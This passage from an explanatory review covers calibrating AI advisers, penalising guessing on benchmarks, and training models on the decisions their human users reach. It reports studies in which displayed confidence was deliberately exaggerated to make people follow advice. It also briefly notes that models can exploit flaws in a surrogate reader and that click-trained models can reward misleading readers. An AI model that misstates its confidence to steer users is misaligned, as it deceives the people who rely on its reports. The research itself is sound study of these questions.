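Zhao and colleagues tested this on a skin-lesion classifier with about 90% accuracy. Before the correction, a hospital using it to decide whether to treat would usually have incurred much larger losses than it expected. Afterwards, its actual and expected losses almost matched. The researchers also tried 500 random loss functions with three actions each. Most of the reduction in the gap between expected and actual losses came within about five rounds. Decisions also improved slightly, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection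 of photographs in up to 1,000 categories, the benefits were smaller, but accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

Finding the worst division is the difficult part. Zhao and colleagues replaced the search with an approximation that a computer can optimize step by step. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that exact decision calibration is computationally inefficient even when users have only two actions. It studies weaker guarantees for yes-or-no questions about groups of classes, such as whether a lesion is one of the dangerous kinds.

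### How accuracy scores reward guessing

The simplest decision in this theory is whether to accept an answer or abstain, but most tests of language models give the wrong incentive even for that. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 10% sure of an answer should guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions might still rank "I don't know" below an answer with factual errors.

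Models become overconfident in this way after pretraining. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text under the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. If raising or lowering a group of its probabilities would improve the score, training pushes the model toward that change. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was much less so. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If only right answers earn a reward, nothing discourages a confident guess.

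Good calibration in pretraining doesn't prevent false statements either. A person's birthday may appear only once in the training text, and a model can't work it out from any pattern. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training has to teach the model to withhold such answers, but scoring it on accuracy discourages this.

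Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 text prints 2 here, which is a slip.) A model that is 60% sure can expect

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

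from answering, so it should abstain. At exactly 75% it would expect 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 and could do either. If t were 0.5, the penalty would be 1, and the model that is 60% sure should answer because it can expect 0.2 points.

The growers' rule applies here too. A wrong answer is a false alarm, which loses t/(1 − t) points, and withholding a right answer is a miss, which forgoes the 1 point it would have earned. Putting these losses into the formula gives a threshold of t.

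Each question must state the penalty for a wrong answer because no single level of caution suits every use. If the penalty is hidden, the best-scoring model will be the one whose caution happens to match it. If the penalty is stated, one model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

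*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, journal version) shows how misleading accuracy can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% wrongly, because it declined to answer 63.2% of the questions. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy. But if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5. GPT-5-mini was not less knowledgeable. When both models were asked for their best guess, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

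The researchers also tested a safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, but it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when a wrong answer lost one point. A developer who compares models by accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including a penalty of zero, for which the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, even though they had been told the penalty, so they would have done better by never answering.

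Stating a confidence threshold works well in a test, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that few users state one in real conversations. Abstaining also withholds information that some users could use. Someone with a low threshold could use an answer that is 60% likely to be right if the model gave it along with that probability. Kalai and colleagues reply that some people ignore low-confidence warnings, so it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from them.

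### Rewarding correct confidence

To give users a probability, a developer can ask the model to state its confidence and reward it for stating the right one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term to the usual reward for correctness. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

A confident right answer earns 1, a wrong answer given with no confidence earns 0, and a confident wrong answer earns −1.

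If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p). This is highest when q equals p, where it simplifies to p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability. In theory, the model can earn the calibration reward without giving up any accuracy.

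Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an honest answer from a model that is 60% sure has an expected score of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% gets a perfect 0. Adding the correctness term raises the honest answer's expected score to 0.36 and leaves the deliberate error at 0. Kalai and colleagues similarly object to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

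The scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, the honest answer at 60% would be worth about −0.07, and the deliberate error would again score higher. Damani and colleagues show that any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties can work if the correctness reward has enough weight.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in two separate experiments. One used HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The other experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. "Other tasks" in the table are question sets from outside the training subject.

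| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | None (original model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
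| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its expected calibration error was 0.37, the same as that of a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims 100% confidence. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.2 points in mathematics.

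Asking the model to think more about its uncertainty reduced calibration error much less than changing the reward did. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without this step.

The results are weaker on unfamiliar tasks. Calibration errors of 0.21 and 0.25 are roughly half of those after ordinary training, but a user who took the stated confidence at face value would still often be misled. The models also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. And a developer can get some of the benefit without changing the reward, by training a second model to judge the first one's answers. In mathematics, the best such judge matched the Brier-trained model's ECE of 0.10 and gave a right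 answer higher confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the Brier-trained model. But this method requires running two models, and it was less well calibrated on other tasks.

*RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. When a model only has to choose from a fixed list, reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a model that sends court documents to the right government office and can answer "none of these". Because the correct choices are known, they train its probabilities directly with a proper scoring rule. They argue that this has the same best solution as a calibration reward but avoids the noise of learning from sampled answers.

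### Whether calibration costs accuracy

A model's accuracy falls when it abstains, because benchmarks count an abstention as a wrong answer. That is why Gemini 3 Pro lost ten points with the safeguard. Giving the best answer with an honest probability needn't lower accuracy, because the confidence can change while the answer stays the same. The small accuracy losses in Damani and colleagues' main experiments, and the small gains in Zhao and colleagues', are consistent with this.

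The training procedure can still reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues tried a version that first trained the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty, then applied the new reward to mathematics. It had the lowest calibration error on other tasks, at 0.18, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, below the original model's 47.8%. The researchers suspect that the worked examples caused the model to lose some of its existing knowledge. The version without them scored 50.9%, so the reward itself probably didn't cause the drop.

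More recent models also show that accuracy and calibration don't necessarily rise together. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained small models to choose from listed options, using both the logarithmic and Brier scores. These SanSi models can pass a question through the same layers several times, in "loops", before giving probabilities. The researchers compared them with ordinary models trained on the same data, testing all the models on 10,027 decisions.

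| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 58.4% | 0.069 |
| SanSi, 3 loops | 70.4% | 0.082 |
| SanSi, 8 loops | 72.0% | 0.093 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73.8% | 0.113 |
| SanSi-2.6B, 8 loops | 75.8% | 0.078 |

The least accurate model had the lowest calibration error (ECE), so a developer who chose by ECE alone would pick it. But the most accurate model had the second-lowest error, which is hard to explain if better calibration requires lower accuracy. Extra loops made the smaller SanSi model more accurate, but its calibration stopped improving after the third loop. By then most answers were close to settled, while the model's confidence in them kept rising. The increase in ECE from 0.082 to 0.093 is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may overstate or understate the effect. If the effect is real, a developer can correct it by lowering the displayed confidence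 after the last loop.

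## The case for training on the decision the person makes

Calibration protects users who act at the right threshold, and accuracy helps users who follow advice when it is better than their own judgement, but neither kind of training measures whether users behave this way. Supporters of training on people's decisions therefore argue that when a person makes the final decision, that decision is the result that matters, and the model is one part of the process that produces it. A correct diagnosis that the doctor rejects does nothing for the patient, but a developer who scores only the model will count it as a success.

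*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) puts the difference in symbols. Let x be the facts of a case, y the right answer, m(x) the model's recommendation and h(x) the person's own judgement. Ordinary training minimizes the average of ℓ(m(x), y), where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Training on the decision minimizes the average of

ℓ(f(x, m(x), h(x)), y)

where f is the decision the person reaches after weighing the recommendation against their own judgement. If the person accepts every recommendation, the two targets are identical. If the person ignores every recommendation, no training of the model can help. Everything in between depends on f, which the developer has to measure, estimate or assume.

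A less accurate model can lead to better decisions. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. One model is right 80% of the time and always shows 80% confidence, so the person does best by accepting all its advice. A second model is right only 75% of the time, but it shows 95% confidence on half of the questions and 55% on the other half, and both figures match how often it is right. The person can accept its advice on the first half and answer the second half alone, which makes them right (95 + 70)/2 = 82.5% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) maps where such reversals occur for a person who switches between accepting advice and answering alone at the right confidence level.

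This example also supports using calibrated probabilities, because the second model has the better Brier score too (0.148 against 0.16). Training on decisions helps further only where good probabilities aren't enough, for example because the user's time is limited, because the user already has most of the model's information, or because the user misreads the numbers. Researchers have proposed a method for each of these cases, but all the methods need a way to measure how well people decide.

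### Testing the person and the AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and an AI solve the test's tasks jointly. The designer of such a test has to specify who the people are and what training they get, what they and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows a formula from economics to compare models:

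Y = f(K, L)

Y is the performance of the person and the AI together, K is the computing budget, and L is the number of minutes the person spends. Setting K to zero gives the performance of the person alone, and setting L to zero gives the performance of the AI alone.

Suppose a person working alone for an hour completes 60 of 100 tasks. Model A completes 75 alone and 80 with the person's help, while model B completes 70 alone and 88 with help. An ordinary leaderboard ranks A first, but a centaur evaluation ranks B first. It also shows how much each side adds, since B raises the person's result by 28 tasks and the person raises B's by 18. If ten more minutes of the person's time would bring B's total to 90, each extra minute adds an average of a fifth of a task, which an employer can compare with wages.

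Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. Researchers typically treat a problem as solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline, a practice they call the "replacement paradigm". Kulveit and colleagues argue that because developers improve what benchmarks measure, this practice steers them towards systems that replace people. It also gives them little reason to work on skills that matter only when someone else is involved, such as asking a clarifying question or expressing doubt. They point out that safety testers already measure what a person can do with a model when they test whether it could help someone design a biological weapon, and that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the danger.

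Part of this argument is economic. Technologies that complement workers tend to raise wages and employment, while technologies that substitute for them can lower both. This is a reason to care about the direction of AI research as a whole, but it doesn't show that training a particular adviser differently will lead to better decisions. A hospital could reject the economic argument and still want to test its doctors together with their software.

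Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would screen models on ordinary benchmarks, then use simulated users to refine how the models work with people, and save real participants for systems close to release. The researchers accept that simulated users based on language models probably understate human biases, tiredness and variety, so they would keep the tests with real participants. They also warn that developers must know that a convenient signal from usage logs measures what it should before they train on it.

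Kulveit and colleagues propose a first test that uses real problems from open-source software projects. It would compare programmers working alone, programmers working with an AI in real time, programmers given the results of an AI that works separately, and the AI working alone. The researchers would record how many problems were solved, how often people were right to accept or override a suggestion, and how well people could program without help before and after. For advisers in general, they would give priority to calibration, the quality of people's overrides and people's sense of control, treating calibration as one of several things that help a person decide.

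This work is still mostly at the planning stage. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's evaluations are in preparation, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and Kulveit and colleagues report no results from theirs. *CentaurEval* (2025) is a working example for programming, but it deliberately selects tasks that coding agents rarely solve alone and that people can't do efficiently by hand. This makes the value of cooperation easy to measure, but it can't show how common such tasks are. The benchmark will also stop being useful once agents can solve the tasks unaided.

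### Supplying what the user lacks

A test of this kind can show that an accurate adviser adds little because it repeats what the person already knows. Alex Moehring, who studies human-AI collaboration at Purdue University, suggested in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the AI be trained to focus on information the person is not already using. The aim would be "the best possible AI tool for humans", which may differ from the best possible tool. Moehring had found that radiologists treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own, although both readings came from the same image.

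In Amin and colleagues' model, the doctor with four clues has an average squared error of 0.25 without the AI. If the AI has seen one of the same clues, the doctor double-counts it and the error rises to 0.28. If the AI has instead seen one new clue, the doctor is right to treat it as independent, and the error falls to 0.20. The two AIs are equally accurate on their own, so no fixed benchmark could distinguish the harmful one from the helpful one.

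With more clues, the less accurate AI can be the better adviser. Suppose three new clues are available. An AI that uses all seven clues has an error of 1/7, or about 0.143, while an AI that uses only the three new ones has an error of 0.333. But a doctor advised by the first AI double-counts four of its clues and has an error of 0.157. With the second AI, the doctor counts every clue once and has an error of 0.143. Training for accuracy and training for the decision conflict here only because the doctor decides, since the first AI would have had an error of 0.143 on its own.

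People often have information that no model receives, such as how a patient looks or sounds. The case for Moehring's proposal is strongest when the AI supplements this information and nobody can type all of it into a computer. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a decision-maker who doesn't know exactly how good the person's and the AI's information is. If the AI's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the person's, this decision-maker can still choose a strategy that is certain to improve the expected result.

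To train an AI this way, a developer needs a record of what people decided before they saw any advice, since that record shows which evidence they had already used. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* provides a way to measure how much a signal would add to existing decisions. *ComplLLM* (2026) turns that measure into a training target for language models, which learn to point out evidence in a text that the decision-maker has overlooked.

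One drawback is that users differ. An adviser that leaves out what an experienced doctor will notice may fail a new doctor who doesn't. Users would also need to know about the omission, because someone who thinks the AI's estimate is complete could follow it when their own evidence should outweigh it.

### Training for the answers the user will accept

Even a user who reads probabilities perfectly may prefer a less accurate model, because checking an answer takes time. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, turn this idea into a training objective. Their user sees the model's answer and confidence, then accepts the answer or solves the problem alone. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the problem alone also deducts λ points for the effort.

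| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | 1 | −β |
| Solve it alone | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Let p be the model's confidence in its answer and a the user's accuracy when working alone. If the confidence is honest, accepting earns p − (1 − p)β on average, which equals (1 + β)p − β. Solving earns (1 + β)a − β − λ. A rational user therefore accepts when

(1 + β)p − β ≥ (1 + β)a − β − λ

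which simplifies to

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

Bansal and colleagues mostly study a user who never makes a mistake when working alone (a = 1), and who loses half a point for solving a problem (λ = 0.5) and one point for a wrong decision (β = 1). The confidence threshold for accepting advice is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. At exactly 75% confidence, accepting earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the same as solving the problem. This user accepts advice that is less reliable than their own work because the effort saved makes up for the occasional mistake.

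The model's accuracy below the threshold no longer matters, because the user will discard those answers. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the easier half of its cases and 70% of the harder half, and its confidence matches. Its accuracy is 80%. The user earns an average of 0.8 points per case by accepting its answers on the easier half and 0.5 by solving the harder half themselves, for an overall average of 0.65. Another model is right on 98% of the easier half but only guesses on the harder half. Its accuracy is 74%, yet the user's average rises to (0.96 + 0.5)/2 = 0.73. A developer would have to choose between these models only if no single model could do well on both halves, for example because the model has to separate two classes with a straight line.

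To train for the user's benefit, Bansal and colleagues write down the expected team utility of each case. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the *true* answer, which is low when the model is confidently wrong. The utility is

(1 + β)q − β, if the model's confidence reaches the threshold

(1 + β)a − β − λ, otherwise

In the main example, the first line becomes 2q − 1 and the second is always 0.5. At 90% confidence, a right answer is worth 0.8 and a wrong answer is worth −0.8. Any answer below 75% confidence is worth 0.5. Training raises the average of these values.

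The flat second line made it hard for training to get started. A model with random starting settings is unsure about nearly everything, so small changes to it don't affect the utility, and there is no way to tell which changes would improve it. Bansal and colleagues solved this by training each model for accuracy first, then switching to the new objective.

They tested it on four real datasets and two artificial ones. The table gives their results for linear models, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Realised utility is the average number of points the user would have earned given the model's actual right and wrong answers.

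| Prediction | Accuracy, usual training | Accuracy, team training | Realised utility, usual training | Realised utility, team training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% | 48.2% | 0.575 | 0.500 |
| Credit lending (German data) | 75.4% | 73.9% | 0.594 | 0.575 |
| Death in hospital (MIMIC) | 88.1% | 87.7% | 0.800 | 0.765 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% | 49.9% | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Two interlocking crescents (artificial) | 88.5% | 86.5% | 0.790 | 0.784 |
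| Scenario1 (artificial) | 85.8% | 69.3% | 0.593 | 0.654 |

Every linear model lost some accuracy. Expected utility, which the models were trained to maximize, rose on five of the six datasets and stayed the same on the German data. But realised utility rose only on Scenario1, which the researchers had designed to illustrate their idea. They also trained small neural networks, with similar results. Across both kinds of model, realised utility fell in all eight tests on real data.

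The formula is probably part of the explanation. Bansal and colleagues write that expected utility encourages calibrated confidence, but above the threshold it rises linearly with q, so it is not a proper scoring rule. If answers have an 80% chance of being right, a user who accepts them earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. When the model states 80%, the formula gives 0.6 for each right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one, an average of only 0.36. When the model states less than 75%, the user takes over and the formula gives 0.5. When it states 100%, the formula gives an average of 0.6. Stating the true probability therefore gets the lowest score of the three, and training pushes the model either to claim certainty or to understate its confidence until the user stops relying on it.

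After the new training, the credit-risk model became unsure of every case. Under the formula, the original model was worth 0.487, slightly less than the 0.5 the user could earn without advice. But the user would have collected 0.575 with the original model's advice, so the new training took away help that the user would have benefited from and left the adviser useless.

Better calibration could sometimes have raised utility more than team training did. On Scenario1, a neural network with the usual training was right on nearly every case, but its realised utility was only 0.854. This implies its confidence was below 75% on about 29% of the cases, which the user then solved needlessly. Team training raised the utility to 0.911 and lowered accuracy by ten percentage points. If the developer had instead raised the original network's confidence to match its accuracy, the user would have accepted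 every recommendation and earned the full 1 point per case.

Bansal and colleagues suspected that their training was getting stuck, so they simplified each dataset to two features and searched the possible linear models exhaustively, but the mismatch remained. They then searched directly for the model with the highest realised utility. On new cases, this raised utility by 0.068 and 0.034 points for the artificial datasets. For the real ones, the largest gain was 0.007, and two results were slightly negative because the chosen model overfitted the training cases. The most accurate model therefore does not always give the highest utility, but on these real datasets it was close to the best linear model.

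No people took part in these experiments. The simulated user is perfectly rational, trusts the displayed confidence, and is equally good at every case. Kulveit and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues' paper as empirical evidence that training for accuracy can hurt teams because people struggle to predict complex models, but a simulation without people can't show that. Bansal and colleagues call for tests with real users and suggest replacing the threshold with whatever rule people turn out to follow. Drivers, for instance, may decide when to override a car's autopilot by looking at the weather and the road.

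### Training through a model of the user

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) measured how people respond to advice, built a model of that response, and used the model to choose how much confidence the adviser displayed. The adviser's answers stayed the same.

For the measurements, the researchers recruited between 49 and 79 people online for each of four tasks. Participants had to identify the period of a painting, the American city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person's income was high or low, given details such as age and education. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and how sure they were. Being more sure raised their pay if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong. Then a marker on the same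 scale showed the AI's advice, and they could move the pointer again. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but never whether a particular answer was right.

People changed their response after only about half of the questions, so Vodrahalli and colleagues split the user model into two small neural networks. The activation model predicts whether a person will change their response, and the integration model predicts how far they will move if they do. Both use the person's first response, the displayed confidence, whether the two agree, and background details such as age and education. On new participants, the activation model gave a higher probability of change to a response that changed than to one that didn't about 81% of the time. The integration model accounted for 73% of the variation in how far people moved.

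The next step was a formula for the display. If the AI's own confidence in its answer is p, its log-odds are A = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the user sees

displayed confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(αA + b))

The number α controls how quickly the display rises with the AI's confidence, and b (β in the paper) sets the minimum display. With α = 1 and b = 0, the display equals the AI's own confidence. Raising b to 1 makes a confidence of 60% appear as 80% and 80% appear as 92%, and the lowest possible display is 73%. Neither number can be negative, so the display always favours the AI's original answer.

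Finally, the researchers chose α and b by training through the user model. For each question in their data, the activation model gives a probability P that the person will change their response, and the integration model gives the revised response r₂. If r₁ is the first response, y the truth and L the logarithmic penalty, the expected loss is

(1 − P) · L(r₁, y) + P · L(r₂, y)

Both networks are smooth functions, so a computer can calculate how a small change in α or b would affect this loss. It then adjusts the two numbers step by step while keeping the user model fixed. This stage requires no new participants.

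An invented case shows the trade-off in the procedure. Someone gives the right answer a probability of 40%, and the AI favours that answer. If the display shows 60%, the person has a 40% chance of moving to 50%, and the expected loss is 0.83. If the display exaggerates and shows 80%, they have a 60% chance of moving to 65%, and the expected loss drops to 0.63. But when the person starts at 60% for the right answer and the AI is wrong, the same exaggeration may pull them down to 35%, and the expected loss rises from 0.58 to 0.83. The exaggeration therefore reduces the loss by 0.20 when the AI is right and increases it by 0.25 when the AI is wrong, so it lowers the average loss if the AI is right in at least 56% of such disagreements.

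With the real data, the procedure set b to a large value, so the display jumped to high confidence as soon as the AI favoured an answer. In simulation, this raised people's final accuracy by 0.7 percentage points when the advice was 75% accurate, 1.9 points at 79%, and 3.1 points at 85%.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then tested the display on new people in the United States, with 50 participants for each task. Each person saw either the original confidence or the exaggerated version. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer improved with the exaggerated version on nearly all tasks, most of all on paintings and cities, where the advice was best. The researchers repeated those two tasks with 50 British participants each, using the display fitted to American data. Accuracy was higher with the exaggerated version by 8.5 points for paintings, 1.7 points for cities and 5.2 points overall. With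 the American and British results combined, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009).

This is direct evidence that people can decide better with less calibrated advice. It is like the earlier example of the person who ignores anything below 85%, but with real people. The conditions, however, suited exaggeration unusually well. The "AI" was the average of answers that earlier participants had given without help, and it was better than the individuals it advised on every task:

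| Task | People alone | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% |

When advice is this much better than the user, almost anything that makes people follow it will help. A further experiment in the appendix to *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* supports this explanation. The researchers divided 100 people among four displays for the painting task. One showed the original confidence, one used the fitted formula, one showed moderate confidence for every answer, and one showed very high confidence for every answer. Adjusted for differences in people's first responses, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the original display, 28.5 with the fitted formula, 26.5 with constant moderate confidence and 29.1 with constant very high confidence. With only about 25 people per display, the last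 three are hard to tell apart. The user model may therefore have added little beyond making the advice sound more confident. People whose display used the fitted formula finished at 82.7% accuracy, below the 90.1% they could have reached by copying the advice.

A harder test would use advice that is sometimes better and sometimes worse than the user's own judgment, so the display would have to encourage reliance in some cases and discourage it in others. In theory, the method can do this. Vodrahalli and colleagues work out the best display for a user who follows advice only if it looks at least ten points more confident than their own answer. This display raises the stated confidence just enough that the user follows the advice, and leaves it unchanged when the advice is too uncertain to justify exaggerating. For other kinds of user, the best display understates the confidence. But this calculation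 requires knowing how often the advice is right at each level of confidence, so a developer must calibrate the model before deciding how much to adjust the display.

The participants also could not discover the exaggeration, because they received no feedback and answered only 32 questions. None were experts doing their own work. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge both limits, agree that the display can mislead people, and say that the method isn't yet suitable for practical use.

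Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, returned to the same painting and sarcasm data with a broader method. Their system can change the display, give the AI's answer directly, or combine that answer with the person's revised one. They fitted the two-stage user model to the data and ran all the comparisons in simulation, with noisier advice than in the later experiments.

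| Method | Accuracy, paintings | Accuracy, sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Person sees the original confidence | 76.8% | 72.2% |
| Person sees the best single adjustment of the confidence | 77.6% | 73.3% |
| AI's answer alone | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| System chooses for each question | 77.7% | 80.6% |

Adjusting the display gained about one point, and the simulated people still did no better than the AI alone. On sarcasm, choosing for each question whether to go back to the person gained far more. The system based this choice on the person's first answer and the AI's confidence, and went back to the person on only 10% of the questions. Much of the benefit of training on the final decision may therefore come from deciding when to consult people, which the developer of a pure adviser can't do.

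Gao and colleagues also offer an answer to the objection that a developer can't know whose losses to train for. Instead of fitting one display to one set of losses, they train a model that predicts the outcome of every available action, including every version of the display. Someone can specify the losses later, and the system picks the action with the lowest predicted loss without retraining. When they set the loss from consulting a person at a tenth of the value of a right answer, the same trained model consulted people on 5% of the sarcasm questions. At a fifth of the value, it consulted them on 2%.

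The guarantee behind this method depends on data that few developers have. For every kind of case, the records must include people's responses to each display the system might choose, so someone must first show real users the misleading displays. Halving the guaranteed limit on error takes about four times as many records. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues generated responses from the user model, but they acknowledge that their results are only as reliable as that model.

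## Training language models on what their readers conclude

Vodrahalli and colleagues could adjust their adviser's display because it consisted of one answer and one number. A chatbot usually answers in paragraphs. A paragraph about a patient may contain a dozen claims, some stated flatly and others hedged, and the doctor may not know until later which ones matter. A developer can't apply the ECE or a Brier reward directly because there is no single confidence figure to compare with an outcome.

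In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score a reader's forecasts instead of the text. The reader asks a model for a paragraph, reads it, and later faces a related question, such as what disease a patient has. The reader then gives each possible answer a probability. The model is "linguistically calibrated" for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated. Readers may interpret words such as "probably" differently, so the same text can be calibrated for one person and not for another.

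Ideally, the researchers would have rewarded the model for the results of real decisions. But it is hard to trace what someone learned from a paragraph through to a decision they made later. They therefore reward the forecast, relying on Zhao and colleagues' proof that calibrated forecasts let people choose well for themselves. Let z be the text, x the later question and y its true answer, and let f(y | x, z) be the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. Then

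reward = ln f(y | x, z)

If a reader gives the true diagnosis a probability of 60%, the model's reward is −0.51, and if the reader gives it 5%, the reward is −3.00. This reward is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule.

### How the training works

Band and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge quiz questions with known answers. They had a language model turn each question into a request for a paragraph on the same topic. Llama 2 7B, the small model they were training, received only the request. The reader later had to answer the original question.

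Llama 2 rarely expresses doubt unprompted, so the first stage, summary distillation, trains it to do so. For each of 10,000 requests, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs from the model. A stronger model, Claude 2, merged them into one and gave each claim a confidence based on how many of the eight contained it. If six of the paragraphs named the same band, the summary might give that band a confidence of about 75%. Training Llama 2 on these summaries taught it to write such a paragraph in a single attempt.

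In the second stage, Band and colleagues built a surrogate reader, a model that stands in for the human user during training. Asking people to read every practice paragraph would have been far too slow, and calling Claude each time would have been expensive. So they had Claude make forecasts from paragraphs on 20,000 questions, and trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists every answer to the question that appears in the paragraph. The other gives each listed answer a probability, and unlisted answers get zero. The researchers expected this imitation to work because reading off a stated percentage is much easier than knowing the answer.

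The final stage is reinforcement learning on another 40,000 questions, with the surrogate reader's forecasts determining the reward. The full reward has two penalties:

ln f(y | x, z) − λ · |1 − Σ f(y′ | x, z)| − β · ln(π(z) / π₀(z))

The surrogate reader assesses each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 1. The first penalty applies to any difference between their sum and 1, and Band and colleagues prove that the score remains proper if λ is greater than 1 (they used 5). In the second penalty, π(z) is the probability that the current model writes paragraph z, and π₀(z) is the same probability before reinforcement learning. This penalty discourages the model from drifting into odd text that happens to exploit flaws in the surrogate reader.

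Suppose the evidence supports answer A at 60%, B at 30% and C at 10%. The table shows the expected reward for four possible paragraphs, without the drift penalty. It follows the researchers' rule of replacing any probability below 0.0001 with 0.0001 before taking the logarithm.

| What the paragraph contains | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| A at 60%, B at 30%, C at 10% | −0.90 |
| A, stated as certain | −3.68 |
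| A at 60%, with no alternatives | −5.99 |
| No answer | −14.21 |

The honest and complete paragraph scores highest by a wide margin. But a paragraph that honestly gives its answer a 60% chance and names no alternatives scores lower than one that claims false certainty, because the first penalty also counts the missing 40%. The reward therefore encourages the model to name other possibilities. It also makes abstaining the worst choice, whereas Kalai and colleagues would have a model withhold answers that fall below the user's confidence threshold.

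### Why misleading the reader doesn't pay

This method combines the arguments for calibration and for training on people. It scores what the person believes after reading, and no false belief can score higher on average than the correct one. Wrongly convincing a reader therefore lowers the model's reward, whereas it could raise the reward of a model trained on clicks or agreement.

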